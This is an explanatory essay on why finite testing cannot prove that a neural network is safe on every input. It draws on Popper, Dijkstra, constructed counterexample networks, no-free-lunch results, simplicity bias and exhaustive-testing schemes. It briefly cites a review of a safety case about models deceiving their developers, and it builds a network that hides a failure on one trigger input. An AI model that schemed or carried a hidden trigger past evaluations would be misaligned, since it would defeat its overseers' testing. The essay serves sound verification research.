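# Why finite testing cannot establish universal claims about neural network behavior

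## What does it mean to say a network is safe on all inputs, and what does a test show?

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a question, into an output, such as a label or an answer. It does this by multiplying, adding and thresholding long lists of numbers, some from the input and others, called weights, from training. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights until the network does well on a large set of examples. People can rarely tell from reading the weights how a network will behave, so developers mostly learn about it by running it on inputs they choose and counting the mistakes in its outputs.

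Every test run is finite, but people often want to claim that a network never does something unsafe. Such a claim covers every input that could arrive, including those nobody tested. Philosophers of science call this gap between finite evidence and universal claims the problem of induction. Programmers ran into the same problem in the 1960s, when their programs had become too large to check by trying them out.

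### The network as a function

A car might use a small classifier to read road signs. The classifier receives a grey picture of 32 by 32 pixels, each with a whole-number brightness from 0 to 255, and returns one of three labels: "stop", "speed limit" or "other". Its weights stay fixed after training, so the same picture always gives the same label. The classifier is therefore a function *f* from the input space *X*, the set of all inputs it can receive, to the three labels. Here *X* contains every possible arrangement of brightness values, most of which look like static.

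A safety property is a rule that labels each input-output pair as acceptable or a failure. The formula φ(x, y) means that output y is acceptable on input x. For the classifier, φ is false when x shows a stop sign and y is "speed limit", and true otherwise. This rule excludes only one kind of error, so a classifier that answers "other" to every picture satisfies it, even though a car relying on that classifier would not stop at stop signs.

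The condition "x shows a stop sign" is also hard to define, because nobody has a formula that picks out the pictures of stop signs. Goodfellow and Papernot argued in *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning* (2017) that any verification has to begin by defining the set of inputs the model ought to get right, and that this set is often much larger than the usual test set. Researchers commonly use a substitute. The most widely studied one, according to Vorobyov and Ilyushin in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026), is local robustness, which takes a picture whose label is known and requires the network to give the same label to every picture within a small distance of it. This property is exactly defined, but it covers only pictures close to ones somebody already has. The logic that follows assumes that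 someone has settled which pictures in *X* show a stop sign.

Some networks in use do not behave like fixed functions. A language model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the software then picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same question can get different answers. Answers from online services vary even when the operator sets the software to always pick the most likely piece, as Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out. Classifiers can vary too. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) distinguishes the theoretical network, a fixed function on exact numbers, from the deployed network, whose output can change with the order in which the hardware adds rounded numbers.

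When outputs vary, "x fails" needs a definition. Szász and colleagues require every output with a non-zero probability to be acceptable. This is too strict to be useful for a language model that samples from its full range of tokens, because every possible text has some tiny probability and so every input fails. A looser definition uses the elicitation probability, which *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines as the chance that one query produces the behavior in question. A developer can then say that an input fails when its elicitation probability exceeds a set limit. Under either definition each input still passes or fails, but one acceptable output no longer shows that the input passes, because the next output may differ. The rest of the argument uses the stop-sign classifier, because the argument is simplest when outputs are fixed.

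### Three claims about failures

In everyday talk, people call a network "safe" without distinguishing between claims that have different logical forms. In the table, ∃ means "there is", ∀ means "for every" and ¬ means "not". *D* is a distribution, which gives each input a probability of occurring, and ε is a small number such as one in a million.

| Claim | In symbols | If one test fails | If all tests pass |
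|---|---|---|---|
| Some input fails | ∃x ∈ X: ¬φ(x, f(x)) | Proved | Open |
| Failures are rare under *D* | P[¬φ(x, f(x))] ≤ ε, for x drawn from *D* | Open | Supported, if testers drew the inputs at random from *D* |
| No input fails | ∀x ∈ X: φ(x, f(x)) | Refuted | Open, unless the tests cover all of *X* |

"No input fails" is a universal claim: it says that a property holds for every input in a stated set. "Some input fails" is its negation, so one of the two is always true. The claim that failures are rare is compatible with both. Suppose the classifier mislabels a single stop-sign picture, and that picture turns up once in ten million draws from *D*. Failures are then rarer than one in a million, but the universal claim is false.

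If the universal claim is true, the failure rate is zero under any distribution on *X*. A failure rate implies the universal claim only if it is exactly zero and the distribution gives every input in *X* some chance of appearing. Sampling cannot establish that the rate is exactly zero. It gives bounds such as "at most one in a million", which allow some inputs to fail.

One failing test refutes the universal claim without any statistics. If the classifier returns "speed limit" for one stop-sign picture, φ is false for that input, so it is not true for every input. The universal claim can still be false when every test passes, as a second network shows.

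Let x\* be a stop-sign picture that nobody has tested. For any picture x, let d(x) be the sum, over all pixels, of the absolute difference in brightness between x and x\*. Since brightness values are whole numbers, d is 0 at x\* and at least 1 everywhere else. A typical network unit computes max(0, z), and |z| = max(0, z) + max(0, −z), so two extra units per pixel are enough to compute d. One more unit computes max(0, 1 − d(x)), which is 1 at x\* and 0 on every other picture. Multiplying that by a large weight and adding it to the score for "speed limit" gives a network *g* that agrees with *f* on every picture in *X* except possibly x\*, which *g* labels "speed limit".

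The networks *f* and *g* have identical test records, but the universal claim is false of *g* and may be true of *f*, so the record cannot entail it. The construction fails only when no untested stop-sign picture is left to use as x\*. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) uses the term "trigger set" for the inputs on which an otherwise safe network fails. The trigger set of *g* contains only x\*.

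It may well be true that nobody builds networks like *g* and that training is unlikely to produce one by accident. The construction doesn't show how common hidden failures are. But a developer who uses these claims to argue that a network is safe is no longer arguing from the tests alone. The argument also depends on a premise about how training works or what the weights look like, and that premise needs its own support.

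### Popper and Dijkstra

The philosopher Karl Popper described this asymmetry in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934, English edition 1959), where he observed that statements about single cases can contradict a universal statement but never imply one. No number of observed white swans proves that all swans are white, but a single black swan disproves it. Popper held that a theory that survives a severe test gains only temporary support, since a later test may overthrow it.

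Popper conceded that a determined defender can always escape a refutation, for instance by changing a definition after the fact. Developers can do the same: if the classifier misreads a stop sign with a sticker on it, they can announce that signs with stickers were never meant to count. They can guard against this by fixing the input set and the safety property before testing starts. Software testing differs from Popper's model in what gets revised after a failure. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* notes, scientists revise the hypothesis after a failed experiment, whereas programmers revise the program after a failed test. Retraining a network produces a different function, so the tests that the old function passed were not tests of the new one.

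The standard source in computing is *Notes on Structured Programming*, where Edsger Dijkstra (1970) wrote that program testing can be used "to show the presence of bugs, but never to ...". The line is a corollary of his argument about black boxes, though people often quote it as a verdict against testing. Someone who sees just a mechanism's inputs and outputs can only sample its behavior. Even for a single hardware multiplier, the sample is a negligible fraction of the possible cases, so whole classes of critical cases may go untried. Users need every case to be right because nobody knows in advance which few they will ask for. Dijkstra concluded that the only hope is to stop treating the mechanism as a black box.

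Dijkstra makes the same remark in *Structured programming*, a working paper from August 1969, and immediately concludes that a proof of correctness "should depend only upon the program text". Dijkstra's *Concern for Correctness as a Guiding Principle for Program Composition* (1970) explains how the text helps. By studying the program's internal structure, a programmer can show that if certain cases work, all the others must work too, so reasoning replaces most of the test cases. Dijkstra still called testing a very efficient way to find bugs.

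Like a program, a neural network has a text, consisting of its weights and the arithmetic that uses them, and this text fixes the output on every input. But it lacks the kind of structure Dijkstra wanted programs to have. He advised programmers to develop program and proof together, and warned that anyone who leaves the proof until the program is finished "can indeed expect severe troubles". Developers who use ordinary training are in that position, because it produces a finished network that nobody designed with a proof in mind.

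Even in principle, having a program's full code is not always enough to certify that it is safe. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) considers programs with no limit on their running time and a rule of the form "never perform this operation". If a program breaks the rule, watching it run for long enough will reveal the violation. But no method based on evidence that a machine can check in finite time can certify every program that follows the rule. For example, one program searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and breaks the rule only if it finds one. Certifying that program would prove Goldbach's conjecture, which says that no such number exists.

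This theorem does not apply to the stop-sign classifier, which performs a fixed number of steps on each of finitely many pictures. A finite computation could therefore settle the universal claim about it. The obstacle is the amount of computation required, which Pérez-Acle shows can also be serious. With a time limit, every rule becomes checkable, but any checker that is always right must take roughly the whole limit on some program.

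### Testing, statistical inference and proof

Black-box testing means running the network and observing only its inputs and outputs. It yields a list of inputs, each with a pass or a failure. Goodfellow and Papernot point out that finding *n* failing inputs shows that at least *n* exist, while a security guarantee needs an upper bound on how many exist. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) makes a similar point about a written argument that a model lacks the abilities it would need to deceive its developers. One of the reviewers' objections is that passing an evaluation for situational awareness (roughly, a model's knowledge of what it is and what situation it is in) shows only that the model did not act on such awareness in that instance, not that it could not.

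Statistical inference adds an assumption about how the test inputs were chosen. If testers draw inputs independently and at random from some probability distribution, called the test distribution, the results support a conclusion about the failure rate on that distribution, which is the probability that the network fails on one input drawn from it. A typical conclusion is "with 95% confidence, the failure rate is at most ε".

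The confidence level in that sentence describes how reliable the testing procedure is. A 95% confidence level means that if testers repeated the procedure many times, each time computing a new bound from a fresh random sample, at least 95% of those bounds would be true in the long run. It is not the share of inputs that are safe, nor the probability that this particular network is safe.

A network's failure rate also depends on which inputs it receives. The deployment distribution, which describes how likely different inputs are when the network is in use, may differ from the test distribution. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data contain very little snow and whose owner lives where it snows all the time. Suppose the classifier fails on every snow-covered stop sign and on nothing else. If such signs make up one in 10,000 test pictures and one in five pictures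 on the owner's winter roads, the failure rate is 0.01% in testing and 20% in use, even though the weights are the same. The truth of the universal claim does not depend on the distribution, so the claim is false of this classifier in both settings.

A proof starts from the weights, so it is a form of white-box analysis, which is reasoning that uses a network's weights or internal activations. According to Vorobyov and Ilyushin, verifiers, the programs that produce such proofs, usually search the stated set for an input that violates the property. If the verifier shows that no such input exists, it has proved the universal claim. If it finds one, that input is a counterexample and disproves the claim, just as a failed test would. Some methods can also end without an answer. Verification is sound if the method reports a property as proved only when the property holds on every input in the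 stated set. Soundness lets one finite computation cover pictures that nobody has run through the network.

A proof guarantees only the property as written. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* argues that, for software in general, a proof shows only that a program conforms to its specification, which may be wrong or incomplete. A proof that the classifier keeps its label on all pictures close to 500 photographs of stop signs doesn't cover side views if none of the photographs was taken from the side. A proof of φ over the whole of *X* would be just as easy to get for the classifier that answers "other" to everything.

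## Does the size of the input space prove that testing must fail?

Dijkstra's argument about black boxes uses the example of a hardware multiplier that takes two 27-bit whole numbers, so it has 2^54 possible input pairs, about 1.8 × 10^16. One multiplication took some tens of microseconds on the machine at his university, and he calculated that trying every pair would take more than 10,000 years.

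Neural networks accept far more inputs than that. The stop-sign classifier reads 1,024 pixels with 256 possible values each, so there are 256^1,024, or about 10^2,466, possible pictures. An 8-bit color image of 224 by 224 pixels has three such values per pixel, or 150,528 in total, which makes about 10^362,507 possible images. A language model's vocabulary consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The number of possible prompts of a given length is the vocabulary size raised to the power of that length, as Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025) point out in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5,000 prompts of exactly 1,000 tokens.

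| Mechanism | Possible inputs | Time to try them all at a trillion per second |
|---|---|---|
| 27-bit multiplier | 1.8 × 10^16 | 5 hours |
| 64-bit multiplier | 3.4 × 10^38 | more than 10^19 years |
| Stop-sign classifier | 10^2,466 | more than 10^2,446 years |
| Language model, prompts of 1,000 tokens | 10^5,000 | more than 10^4,980 years |
| Color image classifier, 224 by 224 pixels | 10^362,507 | more than 10^362,487 years |

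Faster computers have made it feasible since 1970 to test Dijkstra's multiplier exhaustively. They won't do the same for the networks, because a computer a million times faster only subtracts 6 from the exponent of the testing time. Excluding inputs that look like static or gibberish doesn't help much either. If only ten of the 100,000 tokens made sense at each position in a prompt, 10^1,000 prompts would remain.

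The number of possible inputs doesn't prove that testing can never show a network to be safe on all of them, though that conclusion may be right.

### Proofs about circuits with too many inputs to test

A 64-bit multiplier accepts 2^128 pairs of numbers, too many for any program to test. *Composing SAT and Algebraic Certificates in Lean for End-to-End Circuit Verification* (Kaufmann and Saccomani, 2026) nevertheless proves 192 different 64-bit multiplier circuits correct for every pair.

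Their method translates the circuit into algebra. Each wire carries a 0 or a 1, so an AND gate with inputs *x* and *y* outputs *xy*, and a NOT gate with input *x* outputs 1 − *x*. For example, a circuit can add two bits *a* and *b* by outputting a carry bit, *ab*, and a sum bit, *a* + *b* − 2*ab*. The carry bit counts double, so the output represents 2*ab* + (*a* + *b* − 2*ab*), which simplifies to *a* + *b*. This shows that the circuit is correct on all four possible inputs without testing any of them.

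To check a multiplier, a program writes an expression for the number its output bits represent and subtracts the product of the two input numbers. It then replaces each gate's output with the gate's polynomial, working back from the outputs to the inputs. If everything cancels, the circuit is correct for every pair of inputs. Some designs contain adders that make the polynomials grow too large. For these, Kaufmann and Saccomani use a SAT solver for one step of the proof. The solver rules out a counterexample by showing that the logical formula describing one has no solution. The proof checker Lean confirmed each final theorem in under seven minutes.

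Reasoning of this kind also works for software. Dijkstra gives the example of a program fragment that halves a number *d* and then, if *d* ≤ *r*, subtracts *d* from *r*. He wants to show that if 0 ≤ *r* < *d* before the fragment runs, the same is true afterwards. After the halving, *r* is less than 2*d*. If *d* ≤ *r*, the subtraction brings *r* below *d* without making it negative. Otherwise *r* is already below *d* and stays the same. These two cases cover every possible pair of values of *r* and *d*.

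Access to a circuit's structure doesn't guarantee that anyone can prove the circuit correct. *On the Systematic Creation of Faithfully Rounded Commutative Truncated Booth Multipliers* (2024) describes multipliers that output only the upper half of the product, rounded. The time needed to prove them correct grew exponentially with the number of bits, and the proof for the 64-bit version was infeasible. That version accepts 2^128 input pairs, as many as each of the 192 circuits that Kaufmann and Saccomani proved correct. The number of inputs therefore can't explain why those proofs succeeded and this one didn't.

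### The missing premise

The argument from size also needs the premise that nothing known about the network links its behavior on the tested inputs to its behavior on all the others. More exactly, a failure on at least one untested input must be compatible with the test results and everything else known about the network. If it is, the test results and this other knowledge together do not entail that the network is safe on every input.

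This premise is false for the multipliers, because the circuit diagram links all the cases. The argument uses the size of the input space only to guarantee that some inputs stay untested. One untested input is enough, so the same problem can arise with 20 inputs as with 10^5,000.

The premise is true of neural networks if people know only the test record and that the mechanism is a neural network. The network *g*, which matches the stop-sign classifier everywhere except on one untested picture, is an example. That construction relied on brightness values being whole numbers, but a similar one works for inputs that vary continuously.

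### A failure between any two test points

Take a network with a single input, a temperature *x* between 0 and 100 degrees, whose output sets the power of a heater in kilowatts. Any output above 10 is a failure. Testers try every tenth of a degree, 1,001 readings in all, and the output always lies between 0 and 10. Its units compute max(0, z), like those of *g*, and the usual name for this function is ReLU, for "rectified linear unit". Now someone adds three more units, which together compute

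b(x) = ReLU(x − a) − 2 ReLU(x − a − r) + ReLU(x − a − 2r).

Up to *a*, all three terms are zero. From *a* to *a* + *r*, only the first term is positive, so *b* rises with slope 1 to a height of *r*. From there to *a* + 2*r*, the middle term changes the slope to 1 − 2 = −1, and *b* falls to zero. Beyond *a* + 2*r*, the slopes add up to 1 − 2 + 1 = 0, so *b* stays at zero. The graph is a triangular bump of width 2*r* on a flat line. *Neural Network Approximation* (2020) calls this shape a hat function and shows that a single layer of three ReLU units represents it exactly.

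Let *a* be 20.02 and *r* be 0.03. The bump then lies between 20.02 and 20.08 degrees, inside the gap between the tests at 20.0 and 20.1, and reaches its peak height of 0.03 at 20.05. If the new units feed into the output with a weight of 1,000, the heater gets an extra 30 kilowatts at 20.05 degrees, which is a failure. The output at all 1,001 tested temperatures is unchanged. Testing every hundredth of a degree would not solve the problem, because a bump a tenth as wide, with an output weight ten times as large, fits into the smaller gaps.

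For the network's output to rise to a given height and fall back between two test points, it has to change more steeply the closer those points are. A developer who knows a limit on that steepness can therefore rule out tall bumps between close test points. With a premise like this, a finite set of tests can sometimes prove a universal claim.

*Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable* (2022) notes that two layers are not enough to confine a bump to a bounded region when a network has many inputs. This is why the network *g* needed an extra layer.

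### Counting the patterns that fit a test record

The bump adds one failure to one network. To see how many possibilities a test record leaves open, suppose a network has only 20 possible inputs and has passed tests on 15 of them. It can pass or fail on each of the other five, so 2^5 = 32 pass/fail patterns fit the record, and the network is safe on every input in only one of them.

Networks exist for all 32 patterns. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) proves that a two-layer ReLU network with 2*n* + *d* weights can produce any outputs on *n* inputs of *d* numbers each. For 20 of the classifier's pictures, that comes to 2 × 20 + 1,024 = 1,064 weights. Networks in use have room for many more exceptions. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimates that GPT-family models can store about 3.6 bits of random data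 per weight. At that rate, a model with 1.5 billion weights, the largest size trained for the paper, could hold more than 300,000 random prompts of 1,000 tokens if it stored nothing else.

If all 32 patterns are equally likely, the chance that the network is safe everywhere is 1 in 32. Before the tests it was 1 in 2^20, or about one in a million. The chance rose only because the tests settled the 15 inputs they covered. Each untested input passes in 16 of the 32 patterns, so its chance of passing is still one half, as it was before the tests.

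This is a small case of the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert published in the 1990s. The best-known statement is in his paper *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*. Loosely, for any two learning algorithms, each makes fewer errors than the other outside the training data on equally many possible target functions. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates this with eight kinds of oatmeal. Someone who has tasted six kinds tries to predict whether each of the other two is tasty, so there are four possible answers. Whatever an algorithm predicts, it is right about both kinds in one of the four cases, wrong about both in another, and right about only one in the remaining two.

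The same holds for predictions from test results. If 15 inputs pass and a tester predicts that the other five will pass too, an average of 2.5 of those five predictions will be correct across the 32 possible pass/fail patterns. Predicting that all five will fail gives the same average.

That sounds absurd because it follows from assuming equal weights. Sterkenburg and Grünwald endorse the criticism that weighting all cases equally amounts to assuming that nobody can learn anything about unseen cases from seen ones. Wolpert (2020) writes in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that the theorems "in no sense" advocate a uniform distribution. He uses it to show that anyone who prefers one learning method to another is relying on some assumption about which problems occur in the world.

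A weaker statement holds without any weights. Sterkenburg and Grünwald say that every algorithm that works from data alone does badly in some situation in which another such algorithm does well. The bump supports a similar claim about testing, that any rule that infers "safe everywhere" from a clean but incomplete test record is wrong about some network.

The counting argument does not rule out having reason to expect untested inputs to pass. Sterkenburg and Grünwald compare the theorems to one half of the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume's argument about induction. In that half, Hume observed that induction could fail without contradiction, so logic alone cannot justify it. To reach a skeptical conclusion, he also had to argue that experience cannot justify it without circularity. The counting argument has no such second half, so it leaves room for evidence from outside the test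 record, and the obvious place to look is how networks learn.

### Training favors simple functions

Training does not pick a function at random from those that fit the data. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, studied a network with seven yes/no inputs, two layers of 40 ReLU units and one yes/no output. It has 2^7 = 128 possible inputs, so there are 2^128 possible functions, about 3.4 × 10^38. They set the weights at random up to ten billion times and recorded which function each network computed. If all functions were equally likely, the same function would almost certainly never have come up twice. Some came up very often, and all of these were simple, meaning that a compression method could describe their 128 outputs briefly. They estimated that the probabilities of different functions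 span 39 orders of magnitude.

In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), Mingard, Rees and colleagues examined how this bias affects trained networks. They trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs, which leaves 2^64 functions that fit the training data perfectly. A learner that chooses among those at random does no better than chance on the other 64 inputs. The trained networks generalized well when the target function was simple and poorly when it was very complex. This happens because two effects cancel. The number of functions that take *K* bits to describe grows like 2^K, so complex functions vastly outnumber simple ones, but the probability of each such function falls like 2^(−K).

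This is the best objection to the counting argument. If training prefers simple functions, the 32 patterns are not equally likely, and training is unlikely to produce a network with a bump at an arbitrary place. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) strengthens the objection by arguing that the standard practice of keeping weights small is already a very strong preference for simple functions, which would count against the heater's bump with its weight of 1,000. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) even argues for a universal bias that would let one algorithm succeed in every interesting domain. Wolpert replies that such attempts to refute his theorems simply assume a particular distribution over problems. That reply is weaker against Mingard and colleagues, who measured the bias in actual networks.

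A toy model shows roughly how much the bias supports the claim that a network is safe everywhere. Suppose that "every input passes" is the simplest pattern, and that each failing input lengthens the description by the log₂ *N* bits needed to identify it among *N* inputs. If probability falls like 2^(−K), each exception divides a pattern's probability by *N*. With 20 inputs and 15 clean tests, the chance that the network is safe everywhere is then 1/(1 + 1/20)^5, or 78%, compared with 3% under equal weights. The universal claim still doesn't follow, because there is a 22% chance that at least one of the five untested inputs fails.

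The 78% also depends on how strong the bias is. Mingard and colleagues consider a weaker bias of the form 2^(−αK), with α below 1. If α is one half, the toy model's 78% drops to 36%. In a large input space, even a small change in α can matter enormously. Let *N* be 10^2,466, the number of pictures that the stop-sign classifier can receive, nearly all of them untested. The expected number of failing pictures is then about *N*^(1 − α). For α = 1.01 this is roughly 10^(−25), and the classifier is almost certainly safe everywhere. For α = 0.99 it is roughly 10^25, and the classifier almost certainly fails somewhere. Random testing would practically never find a failure in either case, because even 10^25 pictures are a tiny share of 10^2,466.

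Real failures don't come as separately listed exceptions, and these percentages aren't estimates for a real network. But the model does show that a claim about every input needs more than the vague premise that training favors simple functions. The developer would have to know how strong that preference is for inputs so rare that no test sample contains them.

The available measurements do not go that far. Valle Pérez and colleagues sampled ten billion random networks, too few to measure the frequency of functions that occur less than about once in ten billion draws, so they extrapolated a fitted curve to reach their 39 orders of magnitude. The strength of the bias also varies with the design of the network. Mingard and colleagues weakened it by drawing the initial weights from a wider distribution. The altered networks still favored the simplest functions over the average one by a factor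 of about 10^25, but this was not enough to offset the number of complex functions, and the networks generalized significantly worse on simple targets. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) reports that the bias also depends on the activation function, the function that each unit computes. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) mentions networks with specialized activation functions that favor complexity instead.

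Training data can also override the preference. Valle Pérez and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers gave photographs random labels. A list of random labels has no short description, yet the networks did not take much longer to memorize it than to learn the correct labels.

The toy model also favored testing by assuming that "every input passes" is the simplest pattern. Training favors simple functions from inputs to outputs, but a simple function can be unsafe. A classifier that labels every picture "speed limit" is about as simple as a classifier can be, and it fails on every stop sign. Tests would catch that failure immediately, but they may miss a shortcut that works on nearly all the pictures people have.

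Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, studied such shortcuts by training networks to classify images of handwritten digits as smaller or greater than 5. The digit's shape determined the answer, its color was a simpler but less reliable clue, and small watermarks at the edge of the image were a more complicated one. Their theory treats the network as a compressor that minimizes the length of its rule plus a penalty for the rule's mistakes. It predicts that a network with little training data will rely on color and that one with more data will switch to shape. With still more data, memorizing the watermarks can lower this total, but they stop helping on images from a new source. The trained networks behaved as predicted. A preference for simplicity made them more or less reliable depending on how much data they had and which misleading clues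 it contained.

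## When can finitely many tests prove a universal claim?

Passing finitely many tests proves a universal claim about a network if the tests include every input the claim covers. If they don't, passing them can still prove the claim when something else known about the network rules out failure on the untested inputs. Both happen in practice, though mostly with small systems.

### Testing every input

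Some working software has so few possible inputs that testers can try them all. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) describes a test setup for a control algorithm already in use, which ran 320 tests per second on each processor core. At that speed, 32 cores can within a day test every input to a program that takes three 8-bit whole numbers and three yes/no flags, which has 2^27 (about 134 million) possible inputs. Most of the time went on checking whether each output was right, since the control algorithm alone could handle about a million cases per second.

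Testers can also run every input in the subset that matters most. Ashmore considers monitoring software that must trigger a "make safe" action under certain conditions. If only a few million inputs meet those conditions, testers can run all of them and prove that the software never fails to act when it should. This claim is universal, but it covers only the inputs that meet the conditions. The tests don't show whether the software also acts when it shouldn't, which the safety argument must cover separately.

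Christensen, Stefani and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center applied exhaustive testing to neural networks in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026). They worked with two simplified, open-source systems that tell pilots how to avoid another aircraft, one by turning left or right and the other by climbing or descending. The right advice for each situation comes from a large table computed in advance. For the real system that inspired these two, even a heavily reduced table needs at least 4 gigabytes of memory, while current flight computers have a few hundred megabytes. A neural network can store most of the table in far less space, but it gets some entries wrong.

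A Safety Net corrects those entries. After training, a program runs the network on every situation in the reference table and compares the answers. Wherever they differ, it saves the reference table's answer in a small lookup table, which the finished system checks before running the network. The turning system uses 40 networks with 53,792 grid points each, and the climbing system uses nine with 4,053,465 each, so the comparison covers about 38.6 million points. The networks alone agreed with the reference table on 99.65% of points in the turning system and 97.77% in the climbing system, leaving roughly 7,500 and 814,000 errors for the lookup tables to fix. The complete systems take up 4.76 and 222.83 megabytes and agree with the reference table at every grid point.

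The guarantee doesn't depend on how well the networks learned or how they generalize. A worse network needs a larger lookup table, but the combined system is still right everywhere on the grid. Christensen and colleagues could therefore train the networks on the same points they tested. They argue that this approach also meets a European aviation requirement to bound a network's error on new inputs, since no grid point is new.

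An aircraft's position varies continuously, however, so nearly every real situation falls between grid points. The finished system rounds each situation to the nearest grid point before looking up advice. The exhaustive test therefore proves that, for every situation in range, the system gives the table's advice for the nearest grid point, but not that this advice suits the actual situation. On the turning system's grid, bearings are 9 degrees apart, and the two largest distances are 48,000 and 56,000 feet, so the system treats an intruder at 52,000 feet as if it were 4,000 feet closer or farther away. If the designers fed the networks exact readings instead, the test would prove nothing about the points in between, where a network could have a narrow bump like the heater's.

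An earlier version of Safety Nets covered the points in between. According to Christensen and colleagues, its designers divided a slice of the input space into 304,000 boxes and used verification tools to check the network across each whole box. They put the boxes that the tools could not confirm into the lookup table. The check covered only one value of the time to closest approach and one pair of aircraft speeds.

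"Right" here means agreeing with the reference table, so any mistake in the table carries over. The two systems are also much simpler than the real ones. A comparable grid for the full turning system would have about 1.2 billion points for each network. One processor could check those in about seven hours at the 20 microseconds per point that the researchers measured for their small networks. Exhaustive testing could therefore handle larger systems than these two, but the stop-sign classifier has 10^2,466 possible pictures, far too many to test.

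### Premises that cover the untested inputs

When testers can't try every input, they need a premise that links tested inputs to untested ones. The simplest examples come from algebra. Goodenough and Gerhart's *Toward a Theory of Test Data Selection* uses the example of a program that should double a number *W*, but the programmer typed *W* × *W* instead of *W* + *W*. The program passes tests at *W* = 2, where both formulas give 4, and at *W* = 0, where both give 0. The difference between the formulas is *W*² − 2*W*, which is zero only at those two values, so a test at any other value reveals the mistake.

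If a polynomial of degree at most *d* is zero at *d* + 1 different points, it is zero everywhere. For each point *p* where the polynomial is zero, we can divide out a factor (*x* − *p*), which lowers the degree by one. After *d* divisions, only a constant remains. The polynomial is also zero at one more point, where none of the factors is zero, so the constant must be zero. A developer who knows only that a program's error is a polynomial of degree at most 2 can therefore prove the program right for every number by checking that it is right for three different numbers.

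The error of a ReLU network is generally not a polynomial. It can be zero over a long stretch and then rise, as the heater's bump does. Limiting the number of units doesn't help, because three were enough to make the bump, and the bump could have been anywhere.

A limit on how steeply the network's behavior changes does rule out such bumps. Let *s*(*x*) be a safety score that is positive when the output on *x* is acceptable. Suppose that the score changes by at most *L* per unit of distance between inputs, a limit that mathematicians call a Lipschitz constant, and that every input lies within a distance *r* of some tested input *t*. Then

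s(x) ≥ s(t) − L·r,

so if every tested score is greater than *L*·*r*, the score is positive on every input.

For the heater, the score can be 10 minus the output in kilowatts. Tests at every tenth of a degree leave no temperature more than 0.05 degrees from a test. If the output changes by at most 2 kilowatts per degree, *L*·*r* is 0.1, so the heater never exceeds 10 kilowatts if every tested output is below 9.9. But the bump rises by 1,000 kilowatts per degree. With *L* at 1,000, every tested score would have to exceed 50, which is impossible because the score is never above 10 when the output is zero or more. Testers would need readings every thousandth of a degree to reduce *L*·*r* to 0.5, and one of those readings would detect the failure at 20.05 degrees.

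This method quickly becomes impractical as the number of input dimensions grows. If each coordinate runs from 0 to 1, and the distance between two inputs is the largest difference in any one coordinate, then a test with *r* = 0.05 covers a cube with sides of 0.1. Ten tests are enough for one dimension and 100 for two, but a 28-by-28 picture of a handwritten digit has 784 dimensions and needs 10^784. No arrangement of the tests can reduce that number, because each test covers at most 10^(−784) of the space. Increasing *r* to 0.25 still leaves 2^784 tests, about 10^236, and makes the required safety margin five times as large. Using straight-line distance instead would increase the number of tests.

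Black-box testing cannot establish an upper bound on *L* either. If two tested inputs are 0.1 apart and their scores differ by 3, then *L* is at least 30. But "*L* is at most 30" is a universal claim about every pair of inputs, so it has to be derived from the weights or from other knowledge of how the system works.

Fewer tests are needed if a network ignores most of its inputs. Suppose a network reads 784 pixels that are each black or white, and someone has shown that whether it passes depends on only ten known pixels. Then 2^10 = 1,024 tests, one for each pattern of those ten, settle the claim for all 2^784 pictures. If nobody knows which ten pixels matter, the tests must include every pattern on every possible choice of ten, about 2 × 10^25 combinations. Each picture covers an enormous number of these. If testers draw 60,000 pictures at random, the expected number of missing combinations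 is less than one, so some set of 60,000 pictures must include them all.

That premise must hold for whether the network passes or fails, not only for its output. Even if a classifier used only ten pixels, 1,024 tests would not prove that it recognizes stop signs, because whether a picture shows a stop sign depends on many more pixels. The tests could prove that the classifier never gives a certain output. In contrast, the network *g*, which fails on one hidden picture, has extra units that use all 1,024 pixels.

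*Finiteness and Bounds of Complete Test Point Sets for Program Verification*, a 1976 report, proves that finitely many tests can establish that two programs are equivalent if both belong to a known finite set. Every program in the set that isn't equivalent to the correct one gives a wrong output on at least one input, so one well-chosen test for each incorrect program is enough. The report also proves that the expected number of tests is at most the logarithm of the size of the set, though particular cases can require many more. If the set contains the correct program and a million others, each wrong on just one input, and each on a different input, testers need a million tests to confirm the correct program.

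A finite test set can even prove a claim about infinitely many inputs. *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines* (Chow, 1978) gives the example of a program that reads a string of any length and prints only the comments, which start with "/\*" and end with "\*/". The program's design has four states, which record, for example, whether it is inside a comment. Chow's tests lead the program into each state, try each kind of character there, and then add more characters to identify the state it has moved to. Passing these tests proves the design right on strings of every length, provided that the correct design has no more than a stated number of states and some other conditions hold.

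Without those extra characters at the end, the common rule of following every transition between states at least once can miss an error in which the program gives the right response but moves to the wrong state. Chow says that the limit on the number of states has to come from human judgment, since nobody has the correct design to count them. A more cautious estimate requires more tests. With three kinds of characters, allowing for one more state roughly triples the number of the longest tests.

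### Reliable and valid tests

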